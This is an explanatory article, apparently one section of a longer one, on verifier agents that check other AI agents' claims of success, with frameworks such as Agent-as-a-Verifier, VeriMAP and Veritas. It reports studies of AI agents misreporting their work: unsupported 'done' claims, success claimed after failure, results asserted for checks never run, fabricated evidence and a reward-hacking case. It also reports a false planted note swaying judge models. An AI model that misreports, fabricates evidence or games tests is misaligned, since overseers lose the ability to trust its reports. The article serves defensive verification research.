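# Verifier agents that check other agents' claims

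## Why an agent's report of success needs checking

A verifier agent is an AI agent that checks another AI agent's report of its own work. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which let it edit files, run commands, query a database or search the web. It chooses an action, reads what the tool returned and chooses again, until it stops and writes a message about what it did. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on parts of one job. The *orchestrator* is the program or agent that divides up the job, assigns tasks, starts other agents and receives their reports.

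The orchestrator usually sees little of the work itself. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents lower down return condensed summaries, and that an agent resuming a long task in a fresh session depends on whatever record the last session left. The next agent therefore starts from a few sentences, and if they are wrong, nothing in its task prompts it to check them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that ended in a confident probability because the later stages never verified that the earlier evidence had any substance. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that an unchecked error can travel down the whole chain.

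### Once round the loop

For example, an orchestrator asks an agent to fix a program's file-export function, which crashes on empty files. Some minutes later the agent replies, "Fixed. All 15 tests pass."

The *producer* is the agent that did the work and reports on it. Its reply contains two *claims*, statements that can be true or false and that someone may act on. The first is that the export function now handles empty files, and the second is that fifteen tests ran and passed. In a verification loop, the producer must also attach *evidence*, material that someone can inspect apart from the producer's wording. Here the evidence would be the test report, a file that the testing program wrote. An *artefact* is any file or program that the work leaves behind, such as the test report or the repaired program. The *trace* is the record of the producer's actions and of what its tools returned.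 The *final state* is the files, data and settings as they stand when the producer stops.

A separate agent, the *verifier*, now receives the claims and the evidence. It reruns the fifteen tests on the final state, and they pass. But the task also has a *requirement*, a checkable condition that must hold before the orchestrator accepts the work. In this case, exporting an empty file must produce a valid file and no error. Passing tests show only that the program works correctly on the cases they cover. The verifier reads the tests and finds that none exports an empty file, so it tries exporting one itself, and the export crashes.

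The loop's decision on a claim is its *verdict*. Here, "All 15 tests pass" is verified and "Fixed" is refuted. (If the verifier had been unable to run the program, the right verdict on both would have been "not verified".) The verifier saves the test output, the command it typed and the crash message as a *receipt*, which lists the evidence for the verdict. The orchestrator sends the crash message back to the producer, which changes the code, adds a sixteenth test for the empty file and reports again. The verifier then has to start over, because its earlier results came from the old code.

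Verifiers also make mistakes. If this one had stopped when the fifteen tests passed, it would have accepted a wrong claim, which is a *false acceptance*. If the export had worked and the verifier had rejected it because of a fault in its own setup, that would have been a *false alarm*. A producer that overlooks empty files when it writes tests may be checked by a verifier that also overlooks them. A kind of error that the producer tends to make and the verifier tends to miss is a *shared blind spot*. The orchestrator may also take "Fixed" to include an *implied claim*, one that nobody wrote, such as that the other export formats still work.

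### How often reports are wrong

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) drew attention to verification in multi-agent systems, though it is now mostly of historical interest. Cemri, Pan and colleagues ran seven frameworks for building such systems on more than 200 tasks and worked with six expert annotators. From a close reading of 150 traces, they identified 14 types of failure in three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. They then had a language model apply this Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) to 1,642 traces. Verification accounts for 23.5% of the failures. In these cases the system stopped too early, checked too little or checked incorrectly. For example, a chess program passed superficial checks but was still faulty.

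Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, wrongly calls this the largest of the three groups of failures. Its share is 23.5%, and the largest of three groups must hold at least a third. A more serious limit is that the figure is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how often an agent that reports success is wrong.

Yang and colleagues provide the best current measurement of how often agents' reports are unfaithful. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one complete report from each session that had one, which gave them 435 reports. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one unfaithful claim, which the records contradict or don't fully support, in 162 reports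 (37.24%). A hundred of those reports had two or more.

The paper did not mark a claim as unfaithful merely because nobody had tested it, and it left claims unresolved when the records were not enough to decide, so its count may miss some wrong claims. However, the sessions come from developers who chose to log their work in public repositories, and the paper warns against reading 37% as the rate for the whole collection.

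The 37% is also not the share of tasks that failed, because an unfaithful claim can be a slip. In a separate set of cases, where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then conceded, one agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten. But 69.3% of the 339 claims classified in that set overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to a branch that the pull request (the proposed change under review) did not track, so it had not delivered the work. Sorting out a case took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was under six minutes.

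Agents that fail at a task sometimes claim to have succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program compares the final state of a database with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these (36%), the closing message still claimed that the job was done, for example that a refund had been issued or a reservation cancelled. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

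The share of failures that ended in a false success also varied by setting. It was nearly half in the airline and retail tasks and 3% in the telecom tasks. The simulated customer can look at the state independently only in telecom. Advani suggests this may explain the difference but rightly treats it as a hypothesis, because there is only one such setting and it produced just 15 false successes. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if independent checking helps.

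A much larger figure comes with *claimproof*, a free software package that stops a coding agent from ending its turn on an unsupported "done". Its page reports that 18,008 of 73,269 completed runs ended in a confident claim of success, and that 12,578 of those (69.8%) had fixed nothing, judged by the test suites of the projects' own maintainers. The package's author produced the count, using text patterns to identify confident claims. The page describes the data only as a public dataset under a CC-BY licence, and doesn't name the dataset or the models.

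The rate depends heavily on which models are used, because it depends on how often the agents fail. Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents* describes the cloud company's release of 80,036 attempts at software problems, mostly by open models of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 generation, of which 13,389 succeeded. If an agent claimed success equally often whether or not it had succeeded, five out of six of its claims would be wrong on that collection, and fewer than one in five on Advani's. So 69.8% is not a general rate for agents, and Yang and colleagues' paper is the better guide to agents in real use.

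In the claimproof count, claims with no evidence in the text were wrong 83.0% of the time, and claims that showed something, such as an exit code or a number of tests, were wrong 69.2% of the time. The overall rate was 69.8%, so only about one claim in twenty can have come without evidence. Nearly all the false claims therefore had something attached that looked like support. This suggests that asking producers for evidence does little good unless someone examines it.

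### Lies, mistakes and checks that never ran

If the producer's reply about the export function is false, the simplest explanation is that the producer made a mistake. It ran the tests, they passed, and it concluded that the bug was gone. The trace confirms everything in the report about the tests, and only a new test with an empty file exposes the error. Repeating the work may not help either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises Mehta's analysis of 1,750 coding runs on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work every time but solved the problem 44% of the time. Models in that study often made the same semantic errors from run to run, confidently and with no visible sign of failure.

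The producer may also have inferred the result of a check it never ran. For example, it may compile a program, see no errors, and write that all fifteen tests pass. Yang and colleagues describe a similar real case. An agent ran a linter, a tool that scans code for errors and bad style, and filtered the output down to one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." The line showed only that the scan had run and applied no fixes, and later validation found a formatting error. In another case, an agent tested a plugin for 19 milliseconds against a mock client and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but the plugin hung on the next attempt.

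An inferred claim can still be true. The fifteen tests might well have passed if the producer had run them. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that the records merely fail to support, and a loop needs a "not verified" verdict as well as a "refuted" one for the same reason.

A producer lies if it reports a pass or makes up a test log when the trace shows that the tests failed. According to claimproof's page, agents make false reports "not by lying" but because they cannot tell a fluent summary from a correct one. This looks too generous. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work through the command line, found fabricated success, with fake evidence, in 26% of failed runs. The fabrication began when the run could no longer recover.

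Whether "lie" is the right word for this depends on what goes on inside the model, which a trace can't establish. Advani read the written reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking and found that it argued that the requested action should have worked, then asserted that it had, without checking the database. That could be called a lie or a mistake. A verifier does not need to decide which, since in both cases it compares the report with the trace and the final state. But because the producer might fabricate evidence, a test log that it typed into its reply is much weaker evidence than one written by the testing program or one from the verifier's own run.

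### When checking is easier than doing the work

Verifier agents are useful because checking work often takes far less skill than producing it. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very long number can take an enormous amount of computation, while checking a proposed answer takes one multiplication. Much software work is somewhat similar. The producer repairing the export function has to find the cause of the crash and remove it without breaking anything else. The verifier tests the repair by exporting an empty file and looking at what happens.

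In Nebius' attempts, checking a solution was easier than producing one. The agents solved the problem in 17% of the attempts, and the unsuccessful ones averaged 58 steps. Checking an attempt meant running a set of tests. Today's models would solve many more of the problems, but checking their solutions would still be easier than producing them.

Those numbers do not include the work of creating a check. Nebius started with about 640,000 pull requests, filtered them down to about 110,000, and finished with 6,411 in which the software installed properly and the tests failed before the human repair and passed after it. Checking was easy because people had already written the tests along with the repairs. It is also easier to refute a claim than to confirm it. One crash was enough to disprove "Fixed", but one successful export would not show whether files with only a header row or only blank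 lines also work.

In some tasks, checking the work is almost as hard as doing it. For example, a customer might ask an airline's agent to change a booking and refund the difference, and the agent might report that it has done both. The verifier can confirm that a refund exists by looking in the database, but to confirm that the refund is correct, it has to read the request, apply the fare rules and work out what the booking should look like, which repeats the producer's work. tau2-bench avoids this problem only because it supplies the correct final state in advance.

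Advani tested five language models as judges on such tasks, giving them the record of the conversation and the tool calls. The best result was a 0.64 chance of rating a false success as more suspicious than a true one, where guessing would give 0.5. Adding the full task specification did not raise it. The judges tended to go by how confident the closing message sounded.

Those judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are old now, but the newer GPT-6 Astra still missed 40% of the unfaithful claims in a set of coding reports when Yang and colleagues gave it the reports with their traces and simply asked it to find any. When they had it check each report claim by claim, with their catalogue of typical errors as a guide, it missed 13%.

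## Turning a report into claims and required checks

Before a verifier can check a report claim by claim, something has to split the report into claims and decide what evidence would settle each one. This kind of splitting goes back at least to FActScore (2023), which broke long generated texts into small factual statements and compared them with retrieved sources. An agent's report needs more than a comparison with sources, because its claims are about what the agent did and the state it left behind, which no reference work covers.

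Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a detailed method for agents. Six language-model roles do the work and an ordinary program controls them. The roles propose checks, run them and criticise the results, but only the program computes verdicts. (The paper calls a requirement an "obligation" and a receipt a "certificate".)

| Role | Job | What it may see and use |
|---|---|---|
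| Extractor | Rewrites the run as a graph of claims | The task, the trace and the final answer, with read-only tools; never the result of a check |
| Compiler | Turns each claim into requirements | For the producer's intermediate claims, also the graph, the trace and the final state; for the final claim, only the task and basic data about the starting environment, with no tools |
| Critic | Attacks the requirements as too weak or too strict | The requirements and the history of earlier attacks, with read-only tools; it runs nothing |
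| Oracle | Proposes ways to check each requirement | Read-only tools and web search |
| Executor | Runs the check and saves the output | Tools for reading and writing files and running commands |
| Judger | Reviews whether the check was sufficient and faithfully run | Tools for reading files and running commands; it can order reruns |

Each role works in a fresh session and passes on structured data rather than a conversation. In the experiments, the tool limits were only prompt instructions, so a role could have broken them.

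### The claim graph

The extractor first produces a graph in which an arrow from claim p to claim c means that the argument for c relies on p. Suppose the producer that replied "Fixed. All 15 tests pass" also explained that a missing header row had caused the crash. Its trace contains a call that edited the code and a call that ran the tests. The controlling program turns each call into an *effect*, a claim that points to the recorded call and its output by a digest (a short fingerprint computed from the data). An effect therefore refers to what the tool returned rather than to the producer's summary of it.

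The extractor then adds *assertions*, which are statements that could be false. In this example, the assertions are "A missing header row caused the crash" and "All 15 tests pass", and an arrow points from the recorded test run to the second. The *final claim* is that the export function now handles empty files.

The extractor finishes before anyone runs a check, so it can't reword a claim in response to a failed check. It can still miss a claim that the report only implies.

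### Requirements from the task alone

For "All 15 tests pass", the compiler may look at the trace and the final state. It might require a rerun of the tests to give fifteen passes and no failures. For an effect, it requires only that the digest match one recomputed from the trace.

The final claim is treated differently. The compiler receives the task and some data about the environment before work began, but not the trace, the reply, the claim graph or the repaired code. It should work out the requirement about empty files from the task. If it had read the reply first, it might have required only that the provided tests pass, and Sun and colleagues want to prevent that narrowing. If the producer had misunderstood the task, the compiler would also pick up that misunderstanding and use it to set the standard for the producer's work.

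Other systems follow the same principle. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) requires a verbatim quotation from the task for every generated requirement and finalizes the list before any trace comes in. *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, gives its finishing check the task and access to the machine, but never the agent's plan or reasons for stopping.

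*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that other people's accounts can harm a verifier's judgment. Judges with tools were given a false one-sentence note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and reached the right answer, then deferred to the note. A producer's own account may sway a verifier less, because the note was attributed to an expert and had roughly half the effect when it appeared in the middle of the trace.

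In a more direct comparison, *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller differences. A separate critic reviewed the work of seven coding models before acceptance, using either the task's requirements alone (task-only review) or the requirements plus the producer's assumptions and claims (claim-guided review). On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, task-only review raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points and claim-guided review by 5.9. When the critic also had the producer's trace, the gains were 9.5 and 8.4. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, task-only review gained more without the trace (6.6 points against 5.1) but less with it (3.9 against 6.1). Task-only review looks slightly better on balance. But a critic that reads the trace has seen the producer's account whatever its instructions, so this doesn't test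 the stricter separation that Sun and colleagues use.

### Too weak or too strict

The critic tests a set of requirements by imagining a state s of the files and data in which the requirements give the wrong answer about a claim c:

- too weak: s meets every requirement, but c is false in s;
- too strict: c is true in s, but s breaks some requirement.

Requiring only that the export finishes without an error is too weak, because a function that writes no file would pass. Requiring that the exported file contain zero bytes is too strict, because a good file with a header row would fail. The critic attacks flaws like these, and each successful attack leads to a repair, for up to four rounds. A claim whose requirements are still under attack after the last round stays unverified.

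Weak requirements let verifiers accept bad work. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports a run in which an agent recorded three clips when the task required one video, and two baseline judges accepted the result.

However, agents that write checks are more prone to the opposite mistake of rejecting valid solutions. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 tasks, given only the instruction and the environment. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless read-only query the task allowed, so its program rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tried the program on its own solution, but that solution also left out the query, and the trial never produced a pass. A critic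 that looked only for missing checks would make this problem worse, since every repair would add another condition.

### From checks to a verdict

For each requirement that survives, the oracle proposes a procedure, such as a test, a file inspection or a symbolic calculation. The executor runs it, and the judger reviews the result and can order up to three reruns. Each check has one of four outcomes: the requirement holds, the check refutes it, the check is unavailable in this environment, or the check failed.

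A check counts as failed if it crashes, times out, produces malformed output or doesn't survive review. Each requirement is marked to show whether the trace is enough to settle it or the evidence must come from the final state, and a check that relies on the trace also fails if the requirement needs final-state evidence. A refutation without conclusive evidence counts as a failed check too.

The program then computes a verdict for each claim from that claim's requirements. Q(c) is the set of requirements for claim c, z(r) is the outcome on requirement r, and L(c) is the verdict on claim c.

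| L(c) | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| REFUTED | z(r) = refuted for some r in Q(c) | A check refutes at least one requirement |
| VERIFIED | Q(c) ≠ ∅ and z(r) = holds for all r in Q(c) | There is at least one requirement, and all of them hold |
| PARTIAL | z(r) ∈ {holds, unavailable} for all r in Q(c), and z(r) = unavailable for some r | Nothing went wrong, but some check was impossible here |
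| UNVERIFIED | otherwise | For example, a check failed |

A single failed check rules out both VERIFIED and PARTIAL. Requirements are marked "must" or "should", and a broken "should" counts as unavailable, so it can't refute a claim. Read literally, the table gives PARTIAL to a claim whose checks were all unavailable. This is odd, because PARTIAL ranks above UNVERIFIED and nobody has confirmed anything about the claim.

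Claims also depend on each other. With the order REFUTED < UNVERIFIED < PARTIAL < VERIFIED, the full verdict V(c) on an intermediate claim that relies on claims p₁ to pₙ is

V(c) = min( L(c), V(p₁), …, V(pₙ) ).

Under this weakest-link rule, a claim can rank no higher than the lowest-ranked claim beneath it. The final claim F is exempt, so V(F) = L(F), with two exceptions. If L(F) is VERIFIED but all the evidence comes from the trace, V(F) drops to UNVERIFIED. If L(F) is VERIFIED with some evidence from the final state, but some of the evidence is limited (for example, from reading the code carefully instead of running it), V(F) becomes SUPPORTED, which ranks between PARTIAL and VERIFIED.

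In the export example, the rerun tests pass and the digest of the recorded test run matches, so "All 15 tests pass" is VERIFIED. The crash on an empty file is conclusive evidence that a "must" requirement is not met, so the final claim is REFUTED.

Suppose the export had worked, but the crash had come from dividing by the number of rows. The claim "A missing header row caused the crash" would be REFUTED, and so would any intermediate claim that relied on it, but the final claim would still be VERIFIED. The exemption makes sense because the user asked for a working export function, and the producer can deliver one while misunderstanding why it works.

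The final claim would be UNVERIFIED if the test export timed out, or if the only evidence were a successful export in the producer's own trace. If the sandbox lacked a library that the export needs but every other requirement held, the verdict would be PARTIAL. An orchestrator that needs a yes-or-no answer should treat both verdicts as "not verified".

### Verdicts against scores

Many verifiers give a score instead. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, developed a refined version for choosing the best of several attempts at a task. A language model reads the trace of an attempt and grades it on a 20-point scale. Internally, the model gives every possible grade a probability, and an ordinary judge reports only the likeliest grade. LLM-as-a-Verifier takes the average weighted by probability instead:

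score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(20) × 20.

A model that assigns 60% probability to grade 15 and 40% to grade 14 gives a score of 14.6 rather than 15. The method averages this score over repeated readings and over three criteria: whether the attempt meets the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors. It then compares attempts in pairs to find a winner.

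The finer scale helps. In one case, of two attempts to speed up a database query, only the correct one had compared its output with the original query's on the real database. A conventional five-grade judge rated the attempts equal in 88 of 100 trials, while the weighted average on 20 grades put the correct one ahead in 77. Using this method to choose among five GPT-5.5 attempts raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2 from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect choice would have reached 92.1%. But the method judges only what the trace shows, without inspecting the final state, and the score doesn't show why one attempt was better.

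Sun and colleagues compared Agent-as-a-Verifier with LLM-as-a-Verifier on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the verifier for both. They took five recorded attempts at each of 89 tasks and replayed the recorded commands to rebuild the final states. Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked attempts by verdict, and a task counted as a success if the top-ranked attempt was one the benchmark had passed. Agent-as-a-Verifier succeeded on 80 tasks and LLM-as-a-Verifier on 74. All five attempts had passed in 50 tasks and none had in three, so the choice of attempt mattered only in the other 36, where Agent-as-a-Verifier succeeded on 30 and LLM-as-a-Verifier on 24.

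The lead is smaller than it looks. GPT-5.6 Luna's probabilities aren't available, so LLM-as-a-Verifier ran without its main feature and used grades written as text. Its best reported setup on the same attempts, with probabilities from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gets about 78 of the 89. A task also counted as a success if several attempts tied for the top verdict and at least one of them had passed. A scheme with five verdicts will produce more ties than one with fine-grained scores, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 30 depended on ties. Its main text and appendix also give different rules for breaking them (fewer broken "should" requirements in one, a larger share of verified requirements in the other).

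What the verdicts do offer is an explanation of each mistake. Agent-as-a-Verifier missed six of the 36 tasks, for three reasons:

- In two, it verified a wrong attempt because it had compared the work with something the producer itself had made.
- In two, it refuted the only attempt that had passed, because it read one clause of the task too literally.
- In two, it couldn't run the decisive checks. One of these needed an image-segmentation model that the sandbox could not run.

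A stronger verifier model repairs only some errors, and it doesn't help much if the requirement itself is wrong. Sun and colleagues reran selected cases with GPT-5.6 Terra in all six roles. On a task to find the fifth most similar document in a collection, Luna had confirmed a wrong answer by consulting the producer's own ranking, while Terra claimed only what the trace and the file showed and returned PARTIAL. But both models verified a database recovery against the producer's own recovered database. Both also refuted a correct video program because it imported sys, a standard Python module, when the task listed only three other packages.

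### Checking while the agent works

The same verifier can run during the task. The producer then submits claims as it works, and the verifier returns a counterexample with any refutation. In two of the three comparisons below, a producer that tried to stop without a receipt was also sent back to work, up to three times for each final claim.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier | Only with / only without |
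|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 / 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 / 6 |
| CyberGym (triggering known software flaws) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 / 3 |

On one FrontierMath problem, the agent first gave the same wrong value with and without the verifier. The value was off by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical test to detect. The verifier refuted it analytically, and the agent then corrected it.

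Each agent attempted each task only once, so some of the differences are luck. Across the three benchmarks, the verifier helped on 30 tasks and hurt on nine. A split this lopsided would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times, so the gain is probably real. It is less clear that checking caused it, because runs with the verifier were also about ten times as long, and the paper doesn't compare the agent with one that spent the same effort on further attempts.

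Checking finished work is also slow. Each attempt took tens of minutes to check, while producing it took about three minutes and cost about two cents. LLM-as-a-Verifier needed about five comparisons per task, each taking a few seconds.

### A wrong program that passed the benchmark

The verifier refuted a program that Terminal-Bench had accepted. The task was to find the dominant eigenvalue of a small matrix A, and an eigenvector for it, faster than the standard numerical library NumPy. An eigenvector v is a vector that A only stretches or shrinks, so A·v = λ·v for some number λ, the eigenvalue. The dominant eigenvalue is the one of largest magnitude. The task stated that the answer must satisfy A·v = λ·v to within a small tolerance.

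For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the program calculated λ and then used the vector (b, λ − a) whenever b was not zero. The algebra is correct, but a computer stores numbers to only about 16 significant digits. After trying 4,083 matrices, the executor found one that breaks the program, in which a and b are about −5.4 × 10²³, c is −0.53 and d is 0.93.

The exact eigenvalue of this matrix differs from a by about 0.5. At that size, however, neighbouring numbers that the computer can store are about 67 million apart, so it rounds λ to exactly a. Then λ − a is zero, and the program scales (b, 0) to length one and returns v = (−1, 0). The two sides of the equation come out as

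A·v = (5.44 × 10²³, 0.53) and λ·v = (5.44 × 10²³, 0).

The second entries should match, but they don't. The correct vector's second entry is only about −10⁻²⁴, but multiplying it by λ gives 0.53, so it can't be ignored. NumPy handles the same matrix correctly, so the task was possible.

The benchmark missed this because its two correctness tests start from the same random seed, so together they cover only one ordinary matrix of each size from 2×2 to 10×10. Its speed test generates 100 more of each size but discards the answers. The producer's own stress test, which used matrices with entries of very different sizes, had reported a failure on a 2×2 matrix, but the producer still delivered the program with the faulty formula.

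Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The term seems too strong. The trace shows that the producer prioritized speed and ignored a warning, but not that it set out to exploit the tests. The refutation is sound, and anyone can repeat it from the saved matrix. It came from reading the task literally, since the task allowed any real matrix up to 10×10. A similarly literal reading led the verifier to reject the video program for importing sys.

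### Writing the checks before the work starts

The orchestrator can also set the requirements when it hands out the work. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriMAP, whose planner divides a job into subtasks and writes checks for each one in advance. Some checks are short Python programs, and others are plain-language instructions for a verifier agent. A subtask passes only if every check passes. If it fails, the producer gets the error message and tries again. After three failed attempts, the planner writes a new plan.

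One example asks whether some real number x is never a solution of

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a.

The producer solved the equation for a, saw that the result divides by zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and answered that neither value is ever a solution. A verifier with no planned checks accepted that reasoning. VeriMAP's planner had written a program that substitutes each value into the original equation. The left side is 16 at x = 2 for every a, so 2 is never a solution, but it is 0 at x = −2 for every a, so −2 always is. The program therefore rejected −2, and the producer corrected its answer on the next attempt.

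Planned checks are stricter than a general instruction to verify. On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, a verifier given a general instruction wrongly passed every task its system got wrong, or 71.6% of all tasks. VeriMAP, which uses planned checks, wrongly passed 23.0%, but it also wrongly rejected 21.6%, while the general verifier rejected no correct work. VeriMAP solved 40.5% of the tasks, compared with 28.4% for the system with the general verifier.

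VeriMAP's advantage over a single agent was smaller. On olympiad mathematics it solved 41.2% of the problems, while its planning model, GPT-4.1, solved 40.8% alone with the same tools. These models are old now, but the approach's main weakness, that the planner has to foresee what could go wrong, doesn't depend on them.

### Checking only what the evidence can settle

A check can also fail because the verifier has nothing to base it on. An agent that writes a checking program explores the environment in front of it and may assume that the program will later see the same things. The Veritas system (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts by listing exactly what evidence the program will receive. Every check must rest on evidence in the list, and if none of it can settle a requirement, the agent must leave that requirement unchecked rather than invent a test. When the final state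 can settle a requirement, it overrides the trace, which is easier to fake.

In a simulated bank, for example, an agent had to verify a customer's identity. In one version of the run, the conversation included the customer's date of birth, but the database had no record of the verification. A checking program written without Veritas accepted the conversation as proof. The Veritas program checked for the database record and correctly rejected the run.

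Veritas also supplies a library of 19,603 domain rules, for requirements that a task leaves unstated, and nine principles for writing checks, such as using the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong. When all systems used the same model, its programs agreed with the official verdicts more often than those from seven ordinary coding agents on all four benchmarks that run the work. It led the best of them by 0.03 to 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but two runs of the same setup can differ by as much as 0.08, so that lead is uncertain. On tau2-bench, removing the writing principles lowered agreement from 0.79 to 0.25, while removing the list of evidence lowered it only to 0.73.

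Even with those principles, the programs were too strict. On Terminal-Bench they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are correct by construction.

Leaving a requirement unchecked can also let wrong solutions pass. One task asked for the positions of certain residues in six proteins, and the agent writing the check couldn't work out the right answer. Two programs written without Veritas compared each solution with a guessed answer and rejected the correct solution. The Veritas program checked only that the file had the right form and that every position held the amino acid cysteine, so it accepted the correct solution. It would also accept a list of the wrong cysteines. None of the wrong solutions in the experiment was of that kind, so the program judged every solution to this task correctly. It reports "PASS" whether or not the cysteines are the right ones, whereas Agent-as-a-Verifier's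 rules would give PARTIAL for a requirement that nobody could check.

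## Tests, builds and formal proofs as evidence

"All 15 tests pass" is a claim about a test run. A verifier that receives only this sentence can't tell which tests ran, on what code, or whether any ran at all. A usable test report contains four things:

| Item | For the export function | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Command | pytest tests/export | The producer may have run only some of the tests |
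| Exit code | 0 | The run may have crashed after printing some passes |
| Full output | The name and result of each of the 15 tests | Skipped tests may go unnoticed |
| Version of the code | Commit 4f2a9c1, with no later edits | The tests may have run before the last change |

A program returns a number called an exit code when it ends, and by convention zero means success. A verifier can read this number without interpreting any prose, but the exit code can mislead. Agents often shorten a long output by passing it to a second program that keeps only the last few lines. The command line then normally returns the second program's exit code, which is zero even if tests failed. Some testing tools also return zero when they find no tests to run. A verifier can catch both problems by reading the full output.

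### Tying a report to a build

Users often run a build, a packaged version of the program, rather than the source code that the producer edited. A digest, or *hash*, can tie a test report to one build. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single byte gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

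Suppose the testing program hashes the build just before the tests start and writes the hash into the report. The verifier then hashes the build that the orchestrator is about to accept. If the two hashes differ, the report is about a different build.

A matching hash doesn't show that the results are genuine, because a producer can copy the right hash into a made-up report. It also doesn't show that the build came from the repaired source code. To check that, the verifier can build the program from the commit and compare hashes again. This works only if building the same code twice gives identical files, and many build tools insert the date or a folder name, which can make the files differ. When they do, the verifier should test its own build instead.

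A verifier can learn about an earlier run from its log if the log is genuine, complete and about the right code. If the verifier reruns the tests, it doesn't have to assume any of this, because it chooses the code and observes the result. A rerun may also expose a test that passes only some of the time, but it adds no evidence about cases the tests don't cover. Logs are still worth keeping for runs that nobody can repeat, such as a test against a live database that has since changed. A producer may alter any record it can write to, so the system that runs the tools should capture the records itself and store them where the producer cannot write to them.

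### What a passing test supports

A test gives the program an input and checks some condition on the output. If f is the export function, xᵢ is the input of test i and Aᵢ is the condition it checks, then fifteen passes establish that

Aᵢ(f(xᵢ)) is true for i = 1, 2, …, 15,

for this build, in this environment, on this occasion. "Fixed" is a broader claim: for every empty file x, f(x) is a valid file and no error occurs. How well the passes support it depends on which inputs the tests use and how much the conditions demand.

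None of the fifteen inputs is an empty file, so the tests never exercise the behaviour that the producer changed. A verifier can discover this without reading the tests by running them on the old code, which crashed on empty files. If all fifteen tests pass there too, they can't distinguish the repaired function from the broken one. A good test of a repair fails on the old code and passes on the new, and Nebius used this rule to filter its pull requests. Coverage tools, which record the lines of code that run during the tests, are less help here. If the crash comes from dividing by the number of rows, exporting a three-row file runs the faulty line without crashing, and the tool counts that line as covered.

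Tests that the producer wrote or edited can also pass because they expect the wrong behavior. Suppose the producer adds a sixteenth test, which exports an empty file and expects an error. This test passes because the function is still broken. This can be an honest mistake, since a producer that believes an empty file should export as zero bytes will probably build that belief into both the function and the test. The verifier should therefore run the original tests, using hashes to confirm that nobody changed them, and review the new tests as part of the producer's work. Tests from other people can have gaps too, as the benchmark's tests for the eigenvector program did.

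The tests may also run on a stale build. In a Python project, for example, they may load the copy of the program installed last week instead of the file the producer has just edited. All fifteen tests then pass, as they did last week, without running the repaired code. The report would look the same even if the repair broke every kind of export. The remedy is to build from a clean copy of the commit and record the hash of what the tests loaded.

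Even the right build can behave differently in another environment. The producer's sandbox may have a newer version of a library, or permission to write to folders that real users can't. The tests may also replace part of the system with a stand-in. In Yang and colleagues' example, the plugin passed its test with the mock client and then hung in real use. A report should therefore list the operating system, the library versions and any stand-ins. If the verifier can't reproduce the real environment, it can verify only the narrower claim that the function works in the test environment.

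### Older versions and random inputs

Writing a correct expected output for every input takes a lot of work. When a trusted older version of the program exists, the verifier can use its output instead. The old export function crashed on empty files but worked on all others, so the repaired one should satisfy

f_new(x) = f_old(x) for every non-empty file x.

The verifier can run both versions on thousands of real files and look for differences. Finding none is strong evidence that the repair hasn't damaged anything else, and this evidence doesn't depend on the producer's choice of tests. However, the comparison can't show that the old version was right, and it provides no evidence about empty files. Harmless differences, such as a date inside the exported file, also cause false alarms unless the comparison ignores them.

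*Property-based testing* needs no older version. The tester states a property that should hold for every input, and a program generates inputs and tries to break it. For the export function, a natural property is that exporting a table t and importing the result gives back the same table:

import(export(t)) = t.

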